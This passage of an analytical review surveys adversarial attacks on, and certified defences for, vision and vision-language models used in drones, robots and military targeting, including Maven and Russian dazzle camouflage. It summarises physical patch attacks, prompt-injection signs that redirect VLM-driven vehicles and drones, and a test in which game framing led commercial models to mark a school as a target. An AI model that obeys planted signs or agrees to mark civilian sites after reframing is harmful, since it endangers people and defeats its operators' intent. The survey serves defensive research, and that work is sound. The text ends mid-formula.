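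The paper's own table lists a method that was slightly ahead at radii of 1.5 and 2, although the paper describes its results as better than all earlier ones up to a radius of 2. That method correctly labelled only 49.8% of unattacked images, so the pretrained system may still be the better choice at those radii. Carlini and colleagues think that at a radius of 3 the denoiser starts to invent details that belong to other classes.

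Denoised smoothing is the clearest case of pretraining helping the defender. A standard diffusion model, which learns to remove many different amounts of noise, worked better as the denoiser than a diffusion model trained only on the amount used in the test. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 72.3% of images cleaned by the standard model and 60.1% of images cleaned by the other.

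The evidence that pretraining the classifier helps is weaker. At a radius of 0.5, a transformer pretrained on a larger dataset had a certified accuracy of 63.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.7% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. But the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 63.8% after a little fine-tuning on denoised images.

Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model once per noisy copy, whereas DiffPure runs it many times. A single step gives a blurrier picture that mostly stays faithful to the original, while repeated steps add sharp details that may be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) later improved the results at larger radii in *DiffSmooth*, certifying 53.0% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5.

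### How small the certified changes are

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each one by ε gives a perturbation of length ε√150,528, or about 388ε. Budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 16/255 correspond to lengths of about 1.5, 6 and 24. Useful certificates cover perturbations up to a length of roughly 0.5 to 3.

A certificate at a radius of 1.5 thus covers nearly every attack within the smallest budget that an image file allows. Undefended CLIP gets almost nothing right under such attacks, so a proven accuracy of 38% or 53% is a large gain, although the tests used different tasks. None of these certificates applies at 4/255. Adversarial training does better at that budget. The best model on RobustBench reaches about 62% accuracy on ImageNet, but only against the attacks that researchers have tried.

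More computation won't extend the guarantee to the 16/255 perturbations used against commercial assistants. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, certifying a length of 24 would require a σ of about 6.4, more than six times the difference between black and white. Higher resolution doesn't help much either. Cohen and colleagues argue that a larger picture tolerates more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat the same content. Doubling the width and height roughly doubles the tolerable noise, but it also doubles the length of a 16/255 perturbation.

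Large changes to a small area quickly use up the radius. Turning three pixels from black to white gives a change of length 3. Repainting a 20-by-10-pixel vehicle so that each value changes by half the range gives a length of about 12. Ordinary camouflage is therefore far outside the guarantee, even though the vehicle fills less than half a percent of the picture.

A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. If the classifier labels a decoy as a tank in every noisy copy of an image, the system will report a tank and certify that answer with the largest radius the number of copies allows. Researchers can calculate certified accuracy because they know the correct labels, which an operator in the field doesn't have.

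### CLIP and open vocabularies

In zero-shot classification, the image's embedding doesn't depend on the list of descriptions. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) therefore stores the embeddings of the noisy copies and reuses them whenever the operator changes the descriptions. A faster version replaces the stored embeddings with a normal distribution fitted to them. Its radius is sometimes slightly larger than the proper certificate's, so it is an estimate rather than a proven bound.

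Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the embedding itself, which many different tasks can then use. They average the embeddings of the noisy copies and prove that an attacked image x′ at distance ‖δ‖ from the original x satisfies

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),f(x)\big)\ge 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)-1,\qquad S=\frac{1+\bar c}{2}$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary encoder, $\hat f$ is the averaged one and $\bar c$ is the average cosine between the noisy copies' embeddings and the original's. If $\bar c$ is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.25 can't lower the cosine below 0.75.

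Keeping a zero-shot label unchanged requires a much stronger guarantee. If an image has a cosine of 0.25 with "tank" and 0.22 with "ambulance", and the two descriptions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, then by the paper's formula for the boundary between two descriptions, the label can flip once the cosine between the image's altered and original embeddings falls to 0.999.

With a small classification layer trained on 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP had a certified accuracy of 72.6% at a radius of 0.5. When it matched COCO photographs to captions without such training, it was right 56.1% of the time on clean images, but its certified accuracy at the same radius was at most 9.3%. Fifty classes are easier to separate than thousands of similar captions, and the extra layer also learned to keep the classes far apart. An operator who wants a useful certificate may therefore have to give up some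 of the freedom to describe objects in any words.

Xia and colleagues also tested their smoothed encoder in LLaVA at 16/255, far beyond any certificate. On a ten-class task, smoothing raised accuracy under M-Attack from 8.2% to 84.8%. This probably overstates the protection, because M-Attack left the smoothed embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.59 to the originals, and a stronger attack can move them further. In a separate test on CLIP, such an attack left only 0.6% of the smoothed embeddings with a similarity above 0.5. Its perturbations had length 16, well below the 24 or more that a 16/255 limit allows.

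### Assistants that answer in text

Voting requires answers that can match, but an assistant rarely writes the same sentence twice. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to group answers that mean the same thing, or to sort them into classes such as harmful and harmless. They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6 with requests that the model should refuse.

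The proof allows the judge to make mistakes, but assumes that it errs less than half the time and equally often in both directions. Real judges may not meet this condition, since they can miss most successful attacks. If a judge misses half the harmful answers, a model that gives harmful answers to 70% of the noisy copies is still judged harmless by majority vote. The certificate then guarantees only that the judge's verdict won't change. Sorting answers into "tank" and "ambulance" should be easier than detecting harmful ones.

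An attacker may also be able to alter the text, and separate certificates for the image and the text don't rule out an attack that changes both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a joint guarantee for the two inputs and applies it to LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter, against changes to the image and a few words added to the prompt.

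The filter's average image radius of 3.76 is larger than any ImageNet result, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because the filter uses a different voting rule. It flags an input if the estimated chance of an "unsafe" vote exceeds about 1 in 22,000. With σ at 1, an input that gets "unsafe" votes on half its noisy copies has a radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under majority voting. Such a sensitive filter could raise many false alarms. The average also covers only 100 examples, chosen because at least one method could certify them.

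### The number of model runs

| Certificate | Noisy copies per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion model and BEiT | 10,000 | About 4 hours on an A100, at the reported 1.5 seconds per copy |
| Xia and colleagues, CLIP and similar encoders | 10,000 | Not given |
| Seferis and colleagues, LLaVA 1.6 | 1,000 | 38 seconds on four A100s |
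| Seferis and colleagues, LLaVA 1.6 | 100 | 2.8 seconds on four A100s |
| Delattre and colleagues, image only | 10,000 | 156 seconds on an H100 |
| Delattre and colleagues, image and text | 10,000 | 500 seconds on an H100 |

Seferis and colleagues found that 100 noisy copies gave about half the certified radius that 10,000 gave, which is close to the ratio between the caps of 1.5σ for 100 copies and 3.2σ for 10,000. A server can therefore process enough copies to obtain most of the radius, but a drone would struggle to.

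Newer methods further reduce the computation needed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling by using networks of up to billions of parameters, built so that their output can change only slowly as the input changes. The paper argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That risk seems minor next to the 29% of photographs that Carlini and colleagues' system couldn't certify at a radius of 0.5. Building a special network also gives up the main advantage of denoised smoothing, which is that it works with existing models.

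### Segmentation masks and patches

Smoothing extends to segmentation by taking a separate vote for each pixel. The system leaves a pixel unlabelled when its vote is too close, which happens mostly where two classes meet. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) correctly certified up to 88% of pixels on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) added a diffusion denoiser and gained 21 points on average across two datasets. This method works with any segmentation model, so it could in principle protect SAM. However, large areas such as roads and buildings dominate the averages for street scenes. A vehicle only a few pixels long is nearly all edge, so the system could leave much of it unlabelled.

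Patches need a different kind of proof because they can change the pixels in a small region by any amount. The defender masks part of the image, classifies what is left, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. On a 224-by-224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough to ensure that at least one fully covers a 32-by-32 patch anywhere in the image. With that mask applied, the patched image is identical to the clean one. If the model classifies all 36 masked copies of the clean image as "tank", it must therefore classify at least one masked copy of the patched image as "tank". The system then either reports a tank or raises an alarm because the classifications disagree. This takes 36 model runs and no random sampling.

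The guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch, including one designed to defeat the defence. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that list several objects in one picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images whose masked copies receive different labels even without a patch. These proofs normally start from a clean test image, whereas *MRCert* (2026) addresses images that already contain a patch when the system receives them.

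The defender has to assume a maximum patch size. *CertMask* (2025), which reduces the number of masks needed, leaves unknown patch sizes and video to future work. Small targets in aerial images are a more basic problem, because a 64-pixel mask that covers a patch on a 20-pixel tank also covers the tank, leaving no evidence of it in the masked copy.

Neither kind of certificate covers repainting or reshaping a whole vehicle. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) try to certify such changes, including changes in shape, size or style. They use text descriptions to determine how each change should move an image's embedding, then certify how far the embedding can move in that direction without changing the model's answer. The proof covers the change only as the text encoder represents it, so experiments are needed to show whether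 real paint moves the embedding in the same direction.

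## Physical tests with patches and cameras

Someone who wants to mislead a drone or a robot usually has to change what its camera sees, because they can't edit its image files. They might put up a printed panel, paint a surface or shine a light on an object.

A digital perturbation reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it, but the printer, the surroundings and the camera all change a printed one. Printers can't reproduce every colour. Distance blurs fine detail, an oblique angle distorts the pattern, and the camera adjusts brightness and compresses the picture. Even a passing shadow can change pixel values by more than a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on attacking robot-control models, reports that a patch computed purely digitally generally stops working once printed.

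Physical attacks therefore use visible patches or textures, which cover only part of the scene but can have any colours there. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, write the altered image as

$$x'=x\odot(1-M)+\delta\odot M$$

The mask M is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern δ replaces the pixels under the patch and leaves the rest unchanged. A patch can fool a classifier without covering the main object, as visible noise did in LaVAN, an early attack cited in *InfraQR* (2026).

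Researchers usually optimize a patch over many simulated angles and lighting conditions so that it doesn't depend on one view. Many then call the patch "physical" without having printed it.

### Small vision-language models and ordinary detectors

Small VLMs can run on a robot's or drone's onboard computer, where they might replace ordinary detectors. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether these VLMs are harder to fool than detectors. They compared five VLMs of 1.3 to 3.1 billion parameters with three fixed-class detectors and three open-vocabulary ones. Using full access to each model, they computed a patch meant to hide the person wearing it, varying its rotation by up to 20 degrees and its brightness by up to 10%. They added the patches to photographs digitally and didn't print or film any.

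A patch also hides part of the person, which alone can make the model miss them. Liang and colleagues therefore counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. The table gives the percentage of these photographs in which the patch made the model fail, and the percentage in which the model returned no box. In the remaining failures, the model drew a box in the wrong place.

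| Model | Type | Failures, everyday photographs | No box | Failures, street scenes | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed classes | 78.3 | 72.8 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| YOLO26s | Fixed classes | 65.3 | 62.2 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed classes | 61.9 | 53.5 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| YOLO-World | Open vocabulary | 18.2 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny | Open vocabulary | 63.6 | 49.4 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
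| Grounding DINO, Base | Open vocabulary | 54.9 | 29.9 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7 | 56.7 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2 | 53.4 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1 | 0.0 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2 | 0.7 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

The five VLMs failed 31% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the fixed-class detectors. However, Liang and colleagues conclude that VLMs can be as vulnerable as detectors, which is true of InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 on everyday photographs.

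The attack may explain much of this difference, because it makes the model less likely to produce the word or symbol that begins a box. This works well on InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2, which return a box only if they first produce a special marker. The other three VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always return some box, so an attacker would do better to move the box than to suppress it.

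MiniCPM-V's results support this explanation. Its failure rate rose from 9.2% to as much as 42.7% when Liang and colleagues reworded the request, even though they had computed the patch for the original wording. A patch designed for the new wording could presumably do at least as well, so 9.2% is a poor guide to the worst case. Rewording lowered InternVL3's failure rate from 57.7% to as little as 28.0%.

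This study also includes white-box evasion tests of Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. The earlier search for attacks on open-vocabulary detectors missed these tests. On everyday photographs, Grounding DINO was nearly as vulnerable as two of the three fixed-class detectors. Its strong results against transfer attacks therefore don't mean it can resist an attacker who has its weights.

Liang and colleagues consider a missing box safer than a misplaced one, because later software can detect that the model returned nothing. But this helps only if the system has other evidence that an object is present. If a drone is searching for vehicles, the model returns no box for either a hidden tank or an empty field. A misplaced box is more dangerous if the system aims at it. On street scenes, the larger version of Grounding DINO misplaced the box in about 39% of the photographs counted.

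One of the photograph collections shows people wearing shirts with adversarial patterns made for older detectors. Before Liang and colleagues added their own patches, each of the 11 models detected at least 95% of these people. The test used only 41 photographs, but it suggests that a printed pattern can stop working when the defender changes models.

### Two more digital tests

Lou and colleagues tested models on driving and robotics questions, grouping 12 attacks by what the attacker can change. Without an attack, the models answered 32.9% of the questions incorrectly.

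| Channel | Number of attacks | Average wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbing the image | 6 | 33.0% to 54.6% |
| Generating or editing an image | 3 | 42.7% to 49.9% |
| Adding instructions | 2 | 49.4% and 64.8% |

The table omits the simple blend of two pictures, which Lou and colleagues treat as a baseline. The highest figure comes from adding false instructions to the user's prompt, which someone standing in front of a camera can't do. The 49.4% comes from giving the model a second image that contains text. That is closer to holding up a sign, but the text still arrives as a separate file.

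PhysPatch's failure in this test is weak evidence about printed patches. Lou and colleagues limited its changes to pixel values to 16/255, even inside the patch, whereas Guo and colleagues' formula replaces those pixels completely.

Guo and colleagues tested their PhysPatch attack digitally on 992 driving photographs, trying to make assistants report a stop sign that wasn't there. It succeeded 40.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 38.4% on LLaVA-1.6 and 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks that change the whole image have succeeded much more often, with *Grounding-Driven Attack* reaching 80.0% on GPT-4o and O-Attack 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6. The tasks and scoring differ, but confining an attack to a small area probably makes it harder to transfer.

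Lou and colleagues imitated some effects of a camera, also without printing or photographing anything. For 400 questions, they rotated the attacked images by up to 15 degrees and changed their size and brightness by up to 20%. This reduced the rate at which FOA-Attack produced its chosen wrong answer from 19.1 points above the no-attack rate to 13.6. The effect of the written instructions barely changed, from 21.6 points to 21.4, probably because readable text doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

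In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe HardPatch, an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the model's final answers. It divides a picture into 49 squares, covers each in turn to see which changes the answer most, and alters up to four of them. The researchers tested it only digitally and name sensor noise, lighting and camera angle as open problems.

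Most of the results are similarity scores between the model's answer and a target such as "Unknown", not success rates. On four open VLMs, the score rose from 0.37–0.52 to 0.80–0.88. The search stops once the score passes 0.8, which explains why the averages are just above that value. GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 averaged 0.76 and 0.77, below that threshold, so some attempts must have failed.

The number of queries the attack needs is also unclear. Ai and colleagues report 100 to 300 per image, but their settings allow 200 trial changes in each of 100 steps, or 20,000 queries for one square. A company could easily notice and block that many similar requests.

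### Printed patches and robot arms

The clearest physical results come from robot-control models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model, while it controlled a real arm. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it in the workspace, roughly facing an overhead camera. The attacker could use the model's internal information but saw only the beginning of the robot's movement.

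Each task had 50 trials with the patch and 50 without. With the patch, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls, drops far too large to be due to chance.

The printed patch did about as much damage as the simulated one. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 81% of its tasks under attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured a 23.5% failure rate on the same set of tasks without a patch, so the attack added about 58 percentage points, compared with 60 and 50 on the two real tasks. Blurring or compressing the simulated images reduced the attack's success by less than two points, so ordinary camera processing may not offer much protection.

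Wang and colleagues didn't report a trial with a harmless printed panel of the same size. In Han and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary-looking patch with no adversarial pattern raised failures from 23.5% to 39.5%. Some of the drop in the real arm's performance may likewise have come from putting an unfamiliar object in view.

Han and colleagues also tested a natural-looking printed patch against a real robot arm that was supposed to put bread in a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and froze again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freezing, but they don't report how many trials succeeded.

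The columns labelled "Physical" in the paper's results table report simulator runs with patches computed on a model trained on real-world data. When the attacker could see only the robot's chosen actions, these patches caused failure in 79.3% of runs, compared with 86.0% for patches computed on a simulator-trained model. Making one patch with this limited access took 204,800 queries by default, which few outsiders could send to someone else's robot.

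### Signs and coloured light

An attacker can also put written instructions where the model will read them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in front of VLM-based systems. In simulation, the signs succeeded up to 95.5% of the time on a drone system that tracks objects, 81.8% on a driving assistant and 72.8% on a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the highest success rate was at least 87%.

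One sign reading "Proceed" failed to make the driving assistant continue towards pedestrians, but a sign with the same word in different colours succeeded, so the result didn't depend on the wording alone.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested written instructions on ten models in simulated and real settings. They report success rates of up to 98% and say that distance, viewpoint and light had little effect. Both papers emphasise their best results, so the average attack will have done worse.

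Burbano and colleagues point out that this attack isn't possible on simpler vision systems. A detector trained only to find vehicles doesn't follow written commands. The broader abilities of foundation models create a new weakness, which an attacker can exploit without gradients.

Light can also mislead models with nothing attached to the object. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) filmed real objects under patterned light and measured the share of video frames that CLIP-type models misclassified. A captioning model that had described "a bowl on a shelf" reported "a coffee table with a built-in sink" when a triangle of light was added to the scene. The captions come from selected frames, so they show that the mistake can happen but not how often.

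Other driving studies use only simulation. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), for example, tests patches in the CARLA simulator. This lets researchers see whether a wrong description leads to a wrong manoeuvre, but not whether the patch still works when captured by a real camera.

### Moving cameras, other sensors and human review

The robot arms worked under fixed cameras a short distance away, but a drone's distance and angle change continuously. A small patch quickly becomes too small in the image to have an effect. At 5 centimetres per pixel, Wang and colleagues' panel would be less than four pixels wide. A pattern covering a vehicle's whole roof would stay visible from much farther away.

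Larger patches were much more effective in Han and colleagues' simulations. When the attacker had full access to the model, patches covering 1% or less of the image had only a modest effect, while those covering 2% caused failure 77% of the time and those covering 5% did so 99% of the time.

A moving camera also gives the system several views of an object. If a patch has an 80% chance of hiding a vehicle from each of five independent viewpoints, it has only a 33% chance of hiding it from all five. Consecutive video frames are much less independent. The robot arms received new images throughout each task and still failed, because the patch stayed in nearly the same position relative to the camera.

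Letting a model zoom in on an image doesn't necessarily protect it from attack. When Lou and colleagues gave models a tool for cropping and enlarging images, the success rate of some attacks, including PhysPatch, rose by up to eight percentage points. The test used only 100 questions, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but a closer view can show the model more of the patch.

Adding a second kind of sensor could make deception harder, since a pattern printed in ordinary ink may not hide a warm engine from a thermal camera. But an attacker may be able to target both sensors. Liang and colleagues cite attacks on systems that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. None of the trials with real cameras described here reports a test against a system that cross-checks different kinds of sensor.

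Human review protects mainly against false targets. A person asked to confirm a strike might see that the supposed tank is an ambulance with a strange panel on its roof, though natural-looking patches like those of Han and colleagues would be harder to spot. But if a patch hides a real tank, the software raises no alert and the reviewer may never see the picture.

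## Evidence from military systems and the war in Ukraine

Armed forces use software that finds vehicles in drone and satellite images, but they disclose little about the models it runs on. The public evidence comes from official descriptions, research prototypes and battlefield reports. It includes no test in which an adversary tried to deceive a fielded system known to use a vision foundation model.

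### What is public about Maven

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Maven's computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite images and drone video and mark each with a yellow box on the operator's screen. Large language models, which Anthropic had supplied up to the time of the article, answer operators' questions and look for patterns in thousands of these detections.

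A language model that receives only the detections has no information about a truck that the vision model missed. If the vision model misses ten trucks on a road, the language model's report to the operator may describe the road as quiet. CSIS doesn't say whether Maven's language models also receive the images.

The type of vision model isn't public either. According to the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven has generated millions of data labels. The agency also planned to buy more than $700 million of labelling services to train vision models. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a personal newsletter, Van Roo puts the training set for Maven's vision models at four million or more labelled military objects. So much labelling suggests specialised training, but a developer could fine-tune a foundation model on the same labels, so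 the figures don't establish whether Maven's models began as a public encoder.

NATO has its own version of Maven, which became fully operational on 22 June 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system supports models from the French company Mistral and from Meta. Meta makes language models as well as vision models such as SAM and DINOv2, and Rozouvan doesn't say which kind NATO uses.

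NGA has also launched a pilot programme to accredit vision models for national security work. It aims to set a government standard for their robustness and reliability, but the programme's public description gives no criteria or results. How much accreditation helps against an adversary depends on whether the tests include adaptive attacks.

### A detector with a second check

Researchers disclose much more about their prototypes. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a targeting system built entirely from public foundation models. Grounding DINO searches drone video for a "military tank". If a box scores above 0.6, the system passes the highest-scoring frame to a small VLM, which confirms or rejects the detection. The team tested the system on a laptop with 55 ten-second clips from the video game *Battlefield 6*.

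| VLM | False targets rejected (15 clips) | Working or destroyed (40 clips) | Tank or infantry fighting vehicle (20 clips) | Time per false target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 97.5% | 85% | 4.4 seconds |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 95% | 90% | 8.6 seconds |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80% | 47.5% | 55% | 2.0 seconds |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.3% | 70% | 70% | 4.8 seconds |

Both Qwen3-VL models rejected all 15 of the trucks, excavators and other vehicles that Grounding DINO had mistaken for tanks. This shows that a second model can correct a detector's ordinary mistakes, but 15 clips is a small sample. A model that wrongly confirmed 18% of such vehicles would have a 5% chance of rejecting all 15. The test also included no real tanks, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Qwen's other results suggest that it recognises tanks, although Barkley and colleagues used different prompts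 for those tests.

The study can't show how many tanks the system would miss, because the team used only clips in which Grounding DINO had detected something. An adversary who lowers Grounding DINO's score for a tank below 0.6 does not need to fool the VLM. This is a realistic concern, since Liang and colleagues' digital patches often worked against the same small version of Grounding DINO.

Nobody in the clips was trying to deceive the software, but some of the mistakes suggest what an adversary might try. Gemma 3 12B described 12 of the 20 working vehicles as destroyed. In a further test, each model had to choose which of three objects to attack. Gemma 3 12B chose correctly in all five scenarios when it used Qwen's descriptions of the images, but in only one when it relied on its own, so good reasoning didn't make up for poor perception. Soot or a smoke pot might therefore be enough to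 make a similar model ignore a working tank, though the study didn't test this.

### CLIP and partly hidden vehicles

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested CLIP-type models on photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle, including the T-72, T-90 and Leopard 2 tanks. The team, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, covered between 0% and 100% of each image with grey shapes that imitated snow, rain, bars and other obstructions.

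The team's robustness score is a model's average accuracy over all levels of cover, divided by its accuracy on uncovered images. Multiplying the score by the uncovered accuracy gives the average, which is more useful to an operator. The last column of the table shows this average for snow, which the team imitated with dots one to three pixels wide.

| Model | Accuracy, uncovered | Robustness score, snow | Average accuracy, snow |
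|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, CNN (RN50x4) | 34.8% | 38.2% | 13% |
| Original CLIP, transformer (ViT-B/16) | 34.8% | 60.0% | 21% |
| CLIPA, 304 million parameters | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| The same CLIPA model with a trained classification layer | 88.0% | 36.0% | 32% |
| Perception Encoder, 320 million parameters | 81.0% | 60.4% | 49% |
| Perception Encoder, 1.88 billion parameters | 88.5% | 71.4% | 63% |

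van Woerden and colleagues conclude that training a classification layer makes the model less robust to snow. That is true relative to its higher starting point, but its average accuracy in snow was slightly higher than before. The extra training greatly improved accuracy on clear images and made little difference overall on obscured ones.

That training used only 16 photographs of each vehicle, or 288 in total, and raised accuracy on clear images by 32 points. The largest model did slightly better with no military training photographs. Both results matter for how quickly a defender could adapt to a new vehicle or disguise.

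Scattered cover reduced accuracy much more than solid cover. With about 80% of the image covered, the smaller Perception Encoder lost 60 points of accuracy to rain but only 22 to vertical bars. Netting or loose foliage might confuse a model more than a solid screen of the same area. But these patterns imitate ordinary obstructions, so the results measure only robustness to corruption.

### Commercial models asked to mark targets

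In November 2026, the testing company Vals AI asked commercial models to find targets in synthetic drone images and real satellite images. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (Vals AI, 2026) reports that refusals were uncommon. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) adds that about half the models complied immediately and almost all did once the testers told them it was a game.

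The satellite test used images of Minab in Iran, where a school is next to a military complex. A US strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it when asked directly, but did so in 28% to 41% of trials presented as a game.

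Nobody had altered the images to mislead the models, so these were not attacks on their vision. A model that marked an ambulance as a target may have mistaken it for a military vehicle, or may have recognised it and marked it anyway. Better perception would help only with the first problem. Vals AI says it didn't measure targeting accuracy, so its results can't be used as a baseline error rate for a real system.

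Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that good scores on a fixed benchmark don't show how a model will behave when operators have to process thousands of its outputs under pressure. It says tests should cover the whole system of models, interfaces, people and command structure. An adversary can exploit weaknesses in any of these. If a commander expects 1,000 targets a day, a decoy may succeed because nobody has time to question it.

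Vals AI considers general-purpose models too slow and demanding for live targeting on a drone. It sees a more immediate use for them in labelling large amounts of battlefield footage to train smaller systems. A foundation model could therefore influence a drone's decisions without running on the drone. If a disguise causes the foundation model to mislabel an object, the smaller system will learn the same mistake.

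### Striped trucks

Pictures posted on social media in late May 2026 showed Russian trucks with vivid white patterns painted over dark green. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes one pattern like a zebra's stripes and another with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both extended over the wheels and tyres. The patterns resemble the dazzle paint that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make ships' courses and speeds harder to judge.

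Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains how the paint could work in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a post from his Radionavigation Lab. A striped truck doesn't look like the trucks in the classifier's training images, so the classifier may fail to recognise it. The advantage lasts only until the defender retrains the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the pattern, and the defender has to retrain the classifier again.

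On this account, the painters exploit the model's poor handling of unfamiliar images, without needing to access the model or calculate gradients. CLIP and other broadly trained models have their clearest advantage over older networks on such images. The paint might therefore work less well on a foundation model than on a detector trained only on ordinary trucks, but there is no published test of this.

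Earlier, in 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its bombers, which seems to have worked the same way. The next year, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Her remark is better evidence than speculation about photographs, but she didn't give a failure rate or name the models.

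Opinions differ on whether the stripes work. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that his forces will hit the trucks however the Russians paint them. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 report, reports that a Russian military blogger was also doubtful. The blogger's view is slightly stronger evidence because Kolesnyk has an obvious reason to play down the paint, while the blogger had less reason to do so.

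Ordinary stripes may have no effect on drones that rely mainly on thermal cameras because, unlike the digital attacks on infrared images, they weren't designed to mislead those cameras.

The paint's effect also depends on what the drone's software does. Newdick thinks the paint is meant to prevent detection while a drone searches for targets on its own. The Russian blogger names the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses AI in the final part of its flight. If a person has already selected the truck and the software only has to follow it, the software may not need to recognise a truck. Bold stripes could then make the truck easier to follow. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a later post from Humphreys's laboratory, says that people still fly battlefield drones remotely.

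### What battlefield reports can establish

The trucks are good evidence that some Russian units take machine vision seriously, because the paint makes a truck much easier for a person to see. They also show that an army can deploy a disguise quickly and cheaply. Humphreys's laboratory reports that both sides keep adapting.

The reports can't show how well the disguise works. Neither side has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks. Ukraine hasn't disclosed which vision models its drones use, and these models may not be foundation models. Videos of burning striped trucks don't show how often the disguise fails, because a drone that flies past a truck without recognising it produces no such video.

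Even accurate counts of destroyed trucks could be misleading. Units on the most dangerous roads may be the first to paint their vehicles, which would make the paint look less effective than it is. A fair comparison would need records of every encounter, including those in which the software reported nothing, along with the weather, the sensor and any human involvement. It would take roughly 80 encounters with striped trucks and 80 with plain ones, under similar conditions, to show reliably that stripes had lowered the recognition rate from 80% to 60%.

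### Faster adaptation by the defender

The stripes also show why a foundation model might help the defender. Suppose an army changes its paint every A days and the defender takes D days to catch up. As long as D is smaller than A, the defender's software is out of date for

$$\frac{D}{A}$$

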